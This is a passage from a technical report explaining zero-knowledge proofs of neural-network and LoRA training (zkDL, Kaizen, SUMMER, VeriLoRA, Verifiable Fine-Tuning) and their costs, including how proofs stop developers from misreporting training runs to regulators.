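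A coarse table can ruin a model even if every lookup is valid. Yoon and colleagues tested this for inference, replacing the non-linear functions in several language models with tables. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs to an inverse square root ranged from 0 to about 65,461. A table with 65,536 entries therefore had steps of almost 1, and 66% of the inputs rounded to zero. Using such tables for the model's normalization layers made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about 1,500 times higher. Tables with 2^24 entries restored nearly all the original accuracy, but each took 64 MiB of memory instead of 256 KiB. Using tables of that size for two other functions in GPT-2 Small made proving take about 2.6 times as long.

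Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, found a way to prove the function ReLU without a table. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the difficulty is proving whether a number is negative. The prover writes each input z as binary digits and commits to them. In a four-digit version, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, where the leading digit counts as −8. The proof then checks three kinds of equation:

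b_i·(b_i − 1) = 0 for every digit b_i

z = b_0 + 2b_1 + 4b_2 − 8b_3

ReLU(z) = (1 − b_3)·z.

The first equation forces every digit to be 0 or 1. The second then determines the digits of z, including the leading digit, b_3, which is 1 exactly when z is negative. These equations use only addition and multiplication, so sumcheck can prove them.

The prover also uses the same digits for rescaling. Dropping the last few digits divides by a power of two, and adding back the highest dropped digit rounds to the nearest integer. But using digits requires the prover to commit to many more values. zkDL's experiments used 32-bit numbers at a scale of 2^16, which by its formulas requires 48 digits for each ReLU input and another 48 for the matching gradient.

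### The backward pass

The backward pass consists mostly of the same operations as the forward pass. Take a layer that multiplies a matrix of activations A, with one row per training example, by its weights W to get Z = A·W. Let G_Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to Z, which the backward pass has already computed. The layer then needs two more matrix products:

G_W = Aᵀ·G_Z

G_A = G_Z·Wᵀ.

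Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. G_W is the gradient the optimizer uses to update the weights, and G_A is the gradient passed back to the previous layer. In the one-weight example, A is 2 and G_Z is the error, −2, so G_W is −4.

The prover proves both products with sumcheck. Swapping a matrix's rows and columns only swaps the variables in its extension, so the value of Aᵀ's extension at (3, 2) is the value of A's extension at (2, 3). The verifier can therefore check values of Aᵀ's extension using the existing commitment to A, and Aᵀ doesn't need the separate lookup proof that Liao and colleagues give it.

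Going back through an activation function means multiplying each gradient by the function's slope at that point. For a smooth function, the prover uses a second table that contains slopes instead of outputs. For ReLU the slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so zkDL reuses the sign digit from the forward pass:

G_Z = (1 − b_sign)·G_next,

where G_next is the gradient coming back from the following layer, after rescaling. If the prover used a different digit here, it could block or let through gradients as it pleased. Because both passes use the same committed digit, it can't.

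The backward pass starts from the gradient of the loss, which is often simpler to prove than the loss itself. For half the squared error, the gradient is the prediction minus the correct answer. For the usual language-model loss, it is the predicted probabilities minus a row with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token, so the developer needs to prove the logarithm in that loss only if it also wants to prove the loss value.

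LoRA reduces the work in the backward pass because the prover can skip the weight gradient G_W for frozen weights. Gradients still have to pass through the frozen layers to reach the trained matrices.

The verifier also has to check that the proof encodes the right formulas. Most language models contain residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + f(x) and its slope is 1 + f′(x). Liao and colleagues include these connections in their description of the forward pass, but their printed formula for the gradient through the feed-forward part of a layer leaves out the 1. Their code may use the correct formula, but a proof of the printed one could be sound and still certify a training step that differs from ordinary LoRA. Soundness guarantees only that the prover followed the encoded procedure, so someone has to compare that procedure with the training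 method the developer claims to have used.

### The optimizer

With plain gradient descent, the update is one multiplication by the learning rate, a rescaling and a subtraction, as in the last two rows of the table. zkLoRA proves this kind of update. Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026) gives the standard equations. For a new gradient g after t completed updates,

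m⁺ = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v⁺ = β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

U = [m⁺/(1 − β₁^(t+1))] / [√(v⁺/(1 − β₂^(t+1))) + ε].

The optimizer then subtracts η·U from the weight. β₁ and β₂ are constants, often 0.9 and 0.999, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The corrections 1 − β₁^(t+1) and 1 − β₂^(t+1) depend only on the step number, so the verifier can calculate them itself.

For the first step of the one-weight example, m and v start at zero and g = −4. This gives m⁺ = −0.4 and v⁺ = 0.016, which the corrections turn into −4 and 16. Ignoring ε, U is −4/√16 = −1, so the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6, whereas plain gradient descent moved it to 0.9.

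The prover doesn't have to prove how it calculated the square root. It supplies an integer s and shows that

s² ≤ V < (s + 1)²,

where V is the number under the root. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this check for the square root in a normalization layer, and it works for Adam too. For a root at a scale of 10, the prover encodes 16 at a scale of 100, as 1,600. The answer is s = 40, because 40² = 1,600 and 41² = 1,681. Division again uses a quotient and a remainder, but the divisor is now secret, so the remainder has to be smaller than a number that the verifier can't see. In ZKBoost, each such division takes seven comparisons and four multiplications. Adam needs at least one square root and one division per trained weight in every step.

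Precision is a bigger problem for Adam than for plain gradient descent. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* warns that a small error in a small v can change the update greatly, because v is under a square root in the denominator. At a scale of 10, the v⁺ of 0.016 in the example rounds to zero, leaving only ε to divide by. A scale of 2^16 is enough for this example, but the square of a 0.001 gradient, 0.000001, still rounds to zero.

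*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proves LoRA training steps that use AdamW, a version of Adam. It recommends 12 to 16 binary digits after the point and says larger models may need 20. Even with 20, the square of a gradient below about 0.0007 rounds to zero. The prover can solve this by storing v at a finer scale than the other numbers. NanoZK already uses different formats for different operations when it proves inference, though each conversion adds constraints.

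The prover also has to commit to the running averages, m and v. If it could choose them freely at each step, it could steer the weights without changing the data. The proof has to show that both averages are zero at the start of training and that each later step uses the averages from the previous step. With Adam, the prover commits to three numbers per trained weight instead of one.

### A complete step in zkDL

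To prove a whole step, the developer commits to the batch, the old and new weights, the gradients and the binary digits or lookup values. The random challenges come only after these commitments. Sumcheck then reduces each large equation to a few values at random points, and the developer shows that these values match the commitments. If every check passes, the verifier accepts the step.

In 2023, zkDL proved training updates for a network with about 10 million weights. According to the paper, no earlier known proof of training had reached a million. The network had eight hidden layers of 1,024 units and trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, in batches of 64. On one A100 GPU, proving took less than a second per update.

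That speed depended on proving many updates together. During training, each layer needs the output of the one before it, and each step needs the weights from the previous step. Once the developer has finished training and committed to these values, the prover can prove the layers and steps in any order. zkDL stacks matrices of the same size from different layers and steps, and runs one sumcheck on the whole stack. Proving everything in sequence took 49 seconds per update, and stacking only the layers within a single step took 6.2 seconds. With 16 steps in a stack, the time fell to 0.84 seconds per update. Larger stacks did not reduce it further, because the GPU ran out of memory and had to move data in and out.

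Verification was slow for a system of this kind. With 16 steps in a stack, checking an update took 0.84 seconds, as long as proving it. With 1,024 steps, checking took 0.19 seconds per update. Sun and colleagues attribute the slowness to the verification procedure, which runs mostly in sequence and makes poor use of a GPU.

zkDL was also some way from proving language-model training. Its worked example is a network of fully connected layers with ReLU and a squared loss. Its soundness theorem assumes that ReLU and its backward pass are the only operations that go beyond addition and multiplication, so it does not cover softmax or Adam's square root and division. The zkDL proof gives each group of steps its own certificate, and joining such certificates into one short proof of a whole run takes a further technique, recursion.

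### Fixed-point proofs and floating-point training

All of these methods prove training in fixed-point arithmetic, but the most common format for training large language models is BF16 (*ZipCCL*, 2026). BF16 stores each number as a sign, an 8-bit exponent and 7 bits for the digits after the leading 1. Some operations, including the optimizer's updates, use a more precise 32-bit format.

The exponent makes the gap between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. In BF16, the gap is 2 just above 256 and about 0.000008 near 0.001. Fixed point at a scale of 2^16 has a gap of about 0.000015 everywhere, so it is more precise than BF16 for large numbers but less precise for the very small ones common in gradients. According to *A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers under Floating-point Quantization* (2025), most large-scale low-precision training uses floating-point formats instead of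 integers because floating point gives smaller errors.

Sumcheck relies on integer sums being the same in any order, which holds as long as they don't overflow. The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order because each addition is rounded. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. To prove a floating-point sum exactly, the prover has to account for the order of the additions and the rounding after each one.

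Provers can handle floating-point arithmetic, but very slowly. Yoon and colleagues compared it with integer arithmetic on the seven large weight multiplications in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, for a single token. The integer version took 95 seconds to prove. By proving a few columns of each matrix and scaling up, they estimated that the floating-point version would take 33.9 hours, almost 1,300 times as long. The two versions used different proof systems, so the number format may not account for the whole difference.

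A developer who wants an exact proof can train in the provable arithmetic from the start. This seems to reduce the accuracy of small models only slightly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues reported little or no loss of accuracy on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. For fine-tuning, Akgül and colleagues reported that perplexity rose by 2% to 3%.

There is less evidence for pretraining a language model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained in 8-bit integer arithmetic so that others can repeat the run exactly. After 400 billion tokens, its loss had drifted about 0.2 nats from that of a BF16 version trained with the same recipe, or about 22% in perplexity. The project used no zero-knowledge proofs, and 8-bit integers are much coarser than the formats most provers use, so a provable run might come closer to BF16. The project chose 8-bit integers partly because its reproducible BF16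 training was about 1.6 times slower.

A proof of a fixed-point copy of the run would not cover a model trained in BF16, but the developer could prove that each BF16 step landed close to the fixed-point result. Akgül and colleagues use such a tolerance to allow for approximation errors, accepting each weight if it falls within a set distance of the calculated value. The tolerance has to be wide enough for honest rounding differences, which lets a dishonest developer shift each weight up or down by that amount at every step. With a tolerance of 0.00001, the developer could move any weight by 0.01 over a thousand steps and still pass every check.

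## How step proofs are joined into a proof of a whole run

A step proof shows that training on one batch turns one set of weights into another. Valid step proofs add up to a proof of a whole run only if each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In the one-weight model with the loss (w·x − y)² and a learning rate of 0.1, training twice on the example x = 1, y = 0 moves the weight from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64. A cheating developer could prove the step from 1 to 0.8, prove another step from 5 to 4, and present 4 as the finished model. Both proofs would be valid, but neither would show where the 5 came from, and it could have come from training on forbidden data.

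The developer could also cheat with the batches, by training on documents outside D or by putting the same few documents in every batch and ignoring the rest. A proof of the whole run has to rule out both kinds of cheating.

### Linking the weights and the batches

To link the weights, the developer commits to them after every step, which gives a chain of commitments C_0, C_1, ..., C_T. C_0 fixes the starting weights, and C_T is the C_W that the regulator has on file. The proof for the step from C_t to C_{t+1} then covers four conditions:

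C_t = Com(W_t; r_t)

C_{t+1} = Com(W_{t+1}; r_{t+1})

B_t = the examples at positions I_t in the dataset committed to by C_D

W_{t+1} = Step(W_t, B_t)

The regulator checks that the commitment at the end of each proof is the same string as the one at the start of the next. Because commitments are binding, the developer can't open the same string as 0.8 in one proof and as 5 in another. With Adam, each commitment also has to include the two running averages and the step number.

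The positions I_t follow from the seed, so a regulator who knows the seed can work out which examples belong in each batch without seeing their contents. The prover proves the Merkle paths of the examples it used to show that they come from those positions. For a set of 50,000 images, the tree needs 2^16 leaves, so each path has 16 hashes. A batch of 16 images scattered across the tree needs up to 256 hashes for the paths, plus the hashes of the images themselves. The prover has to prove all this hashing along with the training step. Ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256 operate on individual bits, which takes many equations to express in a finite field, so provers often use hash functions designed for field arithmetic, such as Poseidon.

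Arranging the tree in training order reduces the hashing, because the 16 images in a batch then sit side by side. The prover needs 15 hashes to combine them and 12 more to reach the root. But this fixes the order before the developer commits to the data, so the regulator can't choose the seed afterwards.

The developer also has to keep the data needed for the proofs. Ten million weights at four bytes each take up 40 MB, so saving them after each of 3,125 steps takes 125 GB. The developer could save fewer copies and recompute the rest, since fixed-point training gives exactly the same result each time.

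Linked step proofs are enough to establish the whole run, but the regulator has to receive and check every one. A run of a million steps would produce 765 GB of proofs at 765 KB per step, the size in Garg and colleagues' test of logistic regression. Checking them would take about 53 hours even at 0.19 seconds per step, the fastest time Sun and colleagues reported for zkDL.

### Recursive proofs

A recursive proof avoids this growth by having each proof also prove that the previous one is valid. Checking a proof is itself a computation, consisting of hashing and arithmetic that end in a yes or no. The prover can therefore write the check as equations and prove that the result was "yes".

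1. The developer proves that the first step leads from C_0 to C_1. Call this proof π_1.
2. The developer proves that it knows a valid π_1 for C_1, and that the next step leads from C_1 to C_2. This is π_2.
3. In general, π_{t+1} shows that the developer knows a valid π_t for C_t and that one more step leads from C_t to C_{t+1}.
4. After the last step, the developer sends the regulator only π_T.

If π_T is valid, the last step was correct and the developer had a valid π_{T−1}. That proof shows the same for the step before it, and so on back to C_0. Cryptographers call this incrementally verifiable computation. Each proof directly checks only one training step and one earlier proof, so π_1,000,000 is no larger than π_2. By contrast, proving each round separately makes the total proof size grow in proportion to the number of rounds, according to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable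 Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023).

Recursion works only if checking a proof takes much less work than the computation it covers. Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues describe this as a strong requirement that limits which proof systems can use the technique. Suppose a training step takes S equations and each recursive proof covers N equations in total. Then

N = S + v(N),

where v(N) is the number of equations needed to express the check of a proof of size N. If v(N) is a tenth of N, then N is about 1.11·S and recursion adds 11% to the number of equations. If v(N) is as large as N, the equation has no solution, because each proof would have to be bigger than the last.

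Recursion also weakens the security argument slightly. The usual security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir method treat its hash function as perfectly random. A recursive prover has to write out the actual hash function as equations, so these proofs no longer fully apply. The system's security then depends partly on the assumption that a well-designed hash function is a good enough substitute for a random one.

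### Recursion with sumcheck

Sumcheck keeps the prover's work low, but its checking procedure is long. A network with ten layers of 1,024 units needs about 30 matrix products per training step, counting the backward pass. Each product takes ten rounds, so a step takes about 300 rounds, not counting activation functions. The recursive prover has to repeat each round's arithmetic, and the hash that produces its challenge, as equations inside the next proof.

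Checking the polynomial commitments at the end can take even more work, because many commitment schemes rely on elliptic curves, whose operations take many field equations to express. Aggregation reduces this work by merging the checks from different steps.

Suppose that one step leaves the verifier to check that the polynomial f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y equals 9 at the point (2, 4), and the next step leaves it to check that g(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y equals 13 there. The arithmetic is modulo 101. Instead of checking both, the verifier picks a random number, say 5, and merges the two polynomials:

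f + 5g = 26 + 12x + 6y.

At (2, 4) this equals 74, which matches 9 + 5·13. If the prover had falsely claimed that f was 10 there, the right-hand side would be 75 and the check would fail. Two false values could cancel each other out for at most one of the 101 possible random numbers. In a field of about 2^254 elements, the chance of that is negligible.

The prover can add each step's polynomial to a running total and leave a single commitment check for the end. In the simplest version, anyone can compute the commitment to a sum such as f + 5g from the commitments to f and g, so the prover can't substitute a different polynomial. When the polynomials are evaluated at different points, the prover first uses another sumcheck to bring the evaluations to the same point.

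Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, combines sumcheck proofs of gradient descent with its own aggregatable polynomial commitments. The paper reports that Kaizen's prover is 43 times as fast as one using generic recursion and needs at most 1/224 of the extra memory. At that speed ratio, a training step that Kaizen proves in 22 minutes would take almost 16 hours with generic recursion.

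### How long Kaizen takes for a whole run

The 22-minute figure comes from the February 2024 preprint, for a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. The proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to verify, however many steps the run had. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that this is a simplified VGG-11 with fewer parameters than the original, although *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* calls it a large model.

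Other accounts of Kaizen give about 15 minutes per step. The more exact figure appears in *AI Auditing with ZK* (Alluri, October 2024), a set of talk slides that also covers two other networks.

| Network, in batches of 16 | Figures from | Proving one step | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Alluri | 193.4 s | 1,021 KB | 73 ms |
| AlexNet | Alluri | 474.4 s | 1,255 KB | 86 ms |
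| VGG-11 | Alluri | 882.0 s | 1,627 KB | 130 ms |
| VGG-11 | February 2024 preprint | 22 min | 1.36 MB | 103 ms |

Alluri does not explain the difference between the two VGG-11 results. A faster computer would reduce the proving time, but it would not make the proof about 20% larger. The later figures therefore probably describe a revised version of Kaizen, or different settings, that accepted a larger proof and slower verification in exchange for faster proving. Nobody has reported a 15-minute proving time with a 1.36 MB proof, so figures from the two sets can't be combined.

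CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass in batches of 16 takes 3,125 steps. Proving those steps one after another would take 32 days at 882 seconds per step, or 48 days at 22 minutes per step. Networks of this kind usually train for many passes. At the faster rate, a hundred passes would take almost nine years to prove, though the regulator would still verify the result in about an eighth of a second.

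zkDL would prove one pass through 50,000 images much faster. At 0.84 seconds per update and 64 images per batch, a pass takes 782 updates and about 11 minutes of proving. But zkDL ran on a GPU and proved a network of fully connected layers. VGG-11 mostly uses convolutions, which apply the same weights at many places in an image and so require far more multiplications per weight. Recursion therefore accounts for only part of the gap. zkDL's verifier would also need about 11 minutes per pass if the prover stacked 16 updates at a time, as in that test.

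With recursion, the prover must still prove every training step. Tan and colleagues point out that for any method that proves the whole training process, the prover's work grows in proportion to the number of iterations. A regulator willing to appoint a trusted auditor could avoid most of that work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that its method is 220 times as efficient as Kaizen on the VGG-11 task, but the auditor has to see the data.

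### Recurrent networks and SUMMER

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. A simple version with one number in its hidden state is

h_i = tanh(w·h_{i−1} + u·x_i),

where x_i is the current item, w and u are weights, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Each training step therefore contains a chain of its own. The prover has to show that the hidden state leaving one position is the one entering the next, and that every position uses the same w and u. In the backward pass, the gradient of each weight is the sum of its gradients at all positions. Leaving out a position would change the update, so the proof has to cover the whole sum.

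Li and Fan (2025) describe *SUMMER* as the first proof of training for recurrent networks that covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates. SUMMER proves the gradient calculations with sumcheck and checks tanh and softmax with lookup arguments. It uses Merkle trees to combine the commitments and proofs from each step into one commitment and one short proof. The trees keep the commitments small, but a Merkle root can contain invalid proofs, so SUMMER also needs recursion to show that the step proofs are correct.

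SUMMER took 70.1 seconds per iteration to prove the training of a character-level text model with 12 million parameters. The proof was 165 KB and took 20 milliseconds to verify. Li and Fan found that SUMMER was 8.5 times as fast as a baseline that used incrementally verifiable computation, and used 11.6 times less memory. At 70.1 seconds each, proving 3,125 iterations would take about two and a half days.

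That makes SUMMER about 12 times as fast per iteration as Kaizen was in the later figures, on a slightly larger model. But parameter counts don't reliably indicate how much computation either test involves. A recurrent network uses each weight once per item in a sequence, while a convolution uses each weight once per position in an image. Some of the speedup may therefore come from the model rather than the proof system.

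### One certificate for a fine-tuning run

For language models, the regulator usually also cares where the data came from and how much of each kind the developer used, not just whether the calculations were right. Akgül and colleagues' Verifiable Fine-Tuning system is meant to cover all of this in one certificate, for light fine-tuning with LoRA that starts from a public base model.

Before training, the developer publishes three hashes. The first fixes the base model. The second fixes the dataset and is the root of a Merkle tree, in which each leaf is a hash of a training example, its expected answer, and a record of its source, its licence and the code that processed it. The third fixes a manifest, which lists the permitted sources and licences, the rules for choosing batches, the optimizer settings and the largest rounding error allowed. Each step proof has to use the settings in the manifest.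 When Akgül and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate or changed one of Adam's constants during a run, the proof failed immediately.

One of the system's two ways of choosing batches is public sampling, in which everyone knows the seed, so the regulator can recompute which positions each batch should contain. The developer then reveals the Merkle paths. In Akgül and colleagues' formula, the leaves contain no secret random string, so someone who had a copy of a document and guessed its source and licence details could check whether the developer trained on it. A copyright holder might welcome this, but it reveals part of what the developer wanted to keep secret.

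With private sampling, the developer proves that every example in the batch belongs to the committed dataset without revealing its position, which makes proving about 6% slower. The seed for the run is also secret, which allows rejection sampling unless someone else helps choose the seed. Membership proofs alone also would not stop the developer from using the same document in every batch.

Quotas limit this freedom. The developer sorts the dataset into categories and proves that the number of examples used from each one stays under a published limit:

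Σ M·e_t ≤ γ.

Here e_t has a 1 for each example in batch t and a 0 for every other example. The matrix M records which category each example belongs to, and γ lists the limits. Suppose the limit for medical texts is 50 per epoch, or full round of training. If the batches in an epoch contain 51 medical texts, the developer can't produce a valid proof. A valid proof shows the regulator that the run stayed within the limit but not which texts it used. The categories come from the labels in the dataset, so a virology paper labelled "general" counts as general.

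Hashes link the weights from one step to the next, but the paper defines them inconsistently, in one place as a hash of the current weights and in another as a hash of the previous hash, the latest update and the learning rate. Only the first definition lets a customer hash the finished model's weights and compare the result with the certificate, so a working system would need to include a hash of the final weights in the final certificate.

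The system then joins the step proofs in a tree. It merges them in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, until one proof is left. A run of 10,000 steps needs 14 rounds of merging. Different machines can merge different pairs at the same time, whereas in a chain each recursive proof can't be started until the one before it is finished.

With LoRA at rank 8 (the rank controls the size of the added matrices) and sequences of 2,048 tokens, proving each step took 16.8 seconds on a server with up to four GPUs. At that rate, 10,000 step proofs would take about 47 hours. Merging them took another 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The final proof took 181 milliseconds to verify. It was 4.1 MB, which is about 19 times the size of a 220 KB step proof but far less than the 2.2 GB that 10,000 separate proofs would take up.

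These timings are hard to interpret because Akgül and colleagues do not name the base model or give its size. They estimate the work needed for a proof from the number of trained parameters and the attention calculations. But activations and gradients also pass through the frozen layers, so a larger base model should make each step slower to prove even if the added matrices stay the same size. Without the base model's size, readers cannot compare the 16.8 seconds with proving times for LoRA steps on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

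Other details are hard to reconcile. The fine-tuning runs are supposed to last one epoch with 64 examples per batch, which is 3,125 steps for the larger dataset of 200,000 examples, but the reported epoch certificates cover 10,000 steps. Akgül and colleagues also estimate that a step proof for a single attention block needs a few million equations. A batch of 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens contains 131,072 tokens, so a layer with 1,024 units would produce 134 million activations, and the prover has to check the rounding of each one. Either the test used a very small model, the timings cover only part of a batch, or the estimate leaves out most of the prover's work.

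## The largest models proved so far, and what proving costs

The largest models with a published proof of a training step have 13 billion parameters. Liao and colleagues reached this size with zkLoRA, which they renamed VeriLoRA for the 2026 NDSS computer security conference. They tested it on six open-weight language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a single LoRA step on one Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU took from 122 seconds for the smallest model to 249 seconds for the slowest, OPT-13B.

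At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps takes about 2.9 days. Each step in these tests trained on only one example, so proving one pass through 200,000 examples, the size of the larger dataset in Akgül and colleagues' tests, would take about 19 months of GPU time. The developer could shorten the wait by splitting the steps among many GPUs, but the total GPU time would stay the same.

VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for every step instead of merging them by recursion. Liao and colleagues report that checking one step takes up to 3.73 seconds, so the regulator would need up to about an hour for 1,000 steps. With Kaizen, the regulator checks only one short proof for the whole run, but proving each step takes more than three times as long as with VeriLoRA, even though Kaizen's network has only 10 million parameters.

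### What the frozen base saves, and what it leaves unproved

With LoRA's two small trained matrices, B and A, a frozen weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + B·A.

In LLaMA-2 7B, one of the models tested, a typical W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 weights. VeriLoRA adds such a pair to only one matrix in each layer, the value projection in the attention mechanism, so at rank 8 it trains about 2.1 million weights across the 32 layers, or 0.03% of the model.

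The developer therefore commits to the base weights once and reuses that commitment for every step. Only the commitments to A and B change. This saves time because committing took 554 seconds for OPT-13B, more than twice as long as proving the step.

It is not entirely clear how much of that time the developer can save. The zkLoRA paper describes these as commitments to intermediate results, which differ at every step, while the later version describes them as commitments to the weights. If the developer had to repeat them at every step, one step on OPT-13B would take 803 seconds, and 1,000 steps would take 9.3 days instead of 2.9.

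Training all the weights would remove the advantage of a frozen base, because the developer would have to commit to the weights again after every update. Committing took 232 seconds for LLaMA-2 7B. Adam triples the number of values to commit to, so with it the commitments alone could take almost 12 minutes per step.

VeriLoRA's proofs also don't cover the training of the base model. If the base is public, the regulator can compute the commitment to the published weights and check that the developer started from them. This check doesn't reveal the base model's training data, which could have included the dangerous virology papers.

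### How much slower proving is than training

On the 3-billion-parameter model, proving took VeriLoRA 122 seconds and an ordinary training step took 0.89 seconds, which suggests an overhead of 137 times. The figure usually given for VeriLoRA is higher, at about 1,000 times, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* repeats it in its review of earlier work.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also reports its own test of VeriLoRA, which gave a much higher figure. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the measured overhead was 5,000 times with an input of 64 tokens and 11,100 times with 2,048 tokens. Taotao Wang is an author of both papers, so this was not an independent replication, though the new figures are unfavorable to VeriLoRA.

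Most of the disagreement seems to come from different figures for how long ordinary training takes. Xia, Xu and Wang took 253 seconds to prove the step with 2,048 tokens. At an overhead of 11,100 times, the ordinary step would have taken 0.023 seconds, whereas in VeriLoRA's tests a step on a model of this size took 1.12 seconds.

A time of 0.023 seconds is too short for the whole model. A LoRA step on 2,048 tokens takes about 57 trillion arithmetic operations, split evenly between the forward and backward passes. An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the step takes at least 0.18 seconds. The 0.023 seconds may be for only one of the model's 32 layers.

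If the 253 seconds of proving cover all 32 layers, the overhead is at most about 1,400 times. If they cover only one layer, the figure of 11,100 could be right, but proving a complete step would take more than two hours. Liao and colleagues describe a proof that covers every layer, but Xia, Xu and Wang needed 47.8 seconds to prove just the forward pass of one layer with zkLLM, an inference prover that uses similar techniques. At that rate, a forward pass through 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, so four minutes for a complete training step seems surprisingly fast.

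The overhead of proving a LoRA step could be anywhere from a little over 100 times to more than 10,000 times. A factor of 1,000 is reasonable for rough estimates, but nobody has measured it cleanly.

### Why proving takes so long

Part of the overhead comes from the size of the numbers. Ordinary training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, which GPUs multiply in tensor cores, circuits built for matrix products. VeriLoRA's field elements are about 256 bits long. A GPU's general integer units work on 32 bits at a time, so they split each element into eight pieces. Multiplying two elements the simple way takes 64 small multiplications, plus a reduction modulo p. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, provers left the tensor cores unused until very recently.

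The witness is also far larger than the model. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 GB in 16-bit format, but proving one LoRA step on LLaMA-2 7B allocated about 2.9 TB of GPU memory. That total adds up the allocations for every layer and phase of the step. The job fits on an 80 GB GPU because the prover reuses memory as it goes.

Attention shows how the witness gets so big. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head compares every token with every other. With 2,048 tokens, this produces about 4.3 billion scores. Ordinary software can process these in small blocks and discard them, but the prover has to account for every one. VeriLoRA also uses five digits and five exponentials for each score, which adds another 43 billion values. Storing just one value per score as a 256-bit field element would take 137 GB.

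The prover then has to commit to much of this data. In VeriLoRA, the prover does this by multiplying each value by a fixed point on an elliptic curve and adding up the results. Hash-based commitments avoid the curves, but the prover has to encode all the data and hash it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes one test in which committing to 268 million numbers this way and proving one polynomial took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

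Xia, Xu and Wang timed each part of a VeriLoRA proof to see which takes longest. In the table, "opening" means proving the values of committed polynomials at the verifier's random points, and "witness generation" means recomputing the training step in field arithmetic.

| | 7B, 64 tokens | 7B, 2,048 tokens | 13B, 64 tokens | 13B, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 38.0 s | 253 s | 44.7 s | 327 s |
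| Share spent on opening | 46.7% | 26.1% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Share spent on witness generation | 3.6% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 18.8% |
| Peak GPU memory | 13.6 GB | 39.9 GB | 20.6 GB | 56.2 GB |
| Verification time | 11.6 s | 39.7 s | 12.8 s | 46.9 s |

Lookup arguments took another 27% to 39% of the proving time at the input lengths tested.

Opening takes a smaller share of proving time with long inputs because part of the work depends only on the model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, opening the weight commitments took about 11.5 seconds at every input length, while opening the commitments to intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds as inputs got longer. Freezing the base model saves work in committing, but the prover must still open the weight commitments at every step.

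Longer inputs spread this fixed proving time over more tokens. A 2,048-token input is 32 times as long as a 64-token input but takes only 6.7 times as long to prove, so the time per token falls from about 0.6 to 0.12 seconds. A developer proving fine-tuning on many short documents would probably save time by packing them into long sequences first.

The slowest step also differs between proof systems. In zkLLM, opening took the most time with 1,024 tokens, but witness generation overtook it with 2,048 tokens and reached 44% of the total. Sumcheck took 80% to 85% of the time in the Expander prover, while commitments took 56% in ZKTorch. A faster method for one of these steps could therefore greatly speed up one prover but barely affect another.

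A proof can't run if the GPU has too little memory. With 2,048 tokens, proving the step for the 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40 GB A100 has, but it finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB A100. The 7-billion-parameter model came very close to the 40 GB limit. Data transfers took at most 8% of the proving time wherever Xia, Xu and Wang measured them, so the problem for these workloads was memory capacity rather than transfer speed.

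Verification also took substantial time. Checking a VeriLoRA step took between 14% and 31% as long as proving it, and up to 46.9 seconds. That is over 12 times the maximum of 3.73 seconds that Liao and colleagues reported. They did not give the length of their training example, which could explain part of the difference, but even VeriLoRA's 64-token inputs took more than 11 seconds to check. At 46.9 seconds per step, a regulator would need 13 hours to check 1,000 steps, and a regulator that checks many developers would need a fair amount of hardware of its own.

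### Proofs of inference have reached much larger models

Proving that a finished model produced a given answer has advanced further than proving how one was trained. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), written with researchers from two universities and other organisations, presents FlashProve, a system for making such proofs. Its suggested uses include checking whether developers comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

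*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second on one H100 when running Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time per token as ordinary serving software on eight H100s across the test runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

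In 2024, zkLLM took about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. FlashProve takes about 0.009 seconds per token, roughly 43 times as fast. Part of the speedup comes from FlashProve's newer GPU, and the two systems differ in other ways too, so the proof techniques alone probably account for less than the full 43-fold difference.

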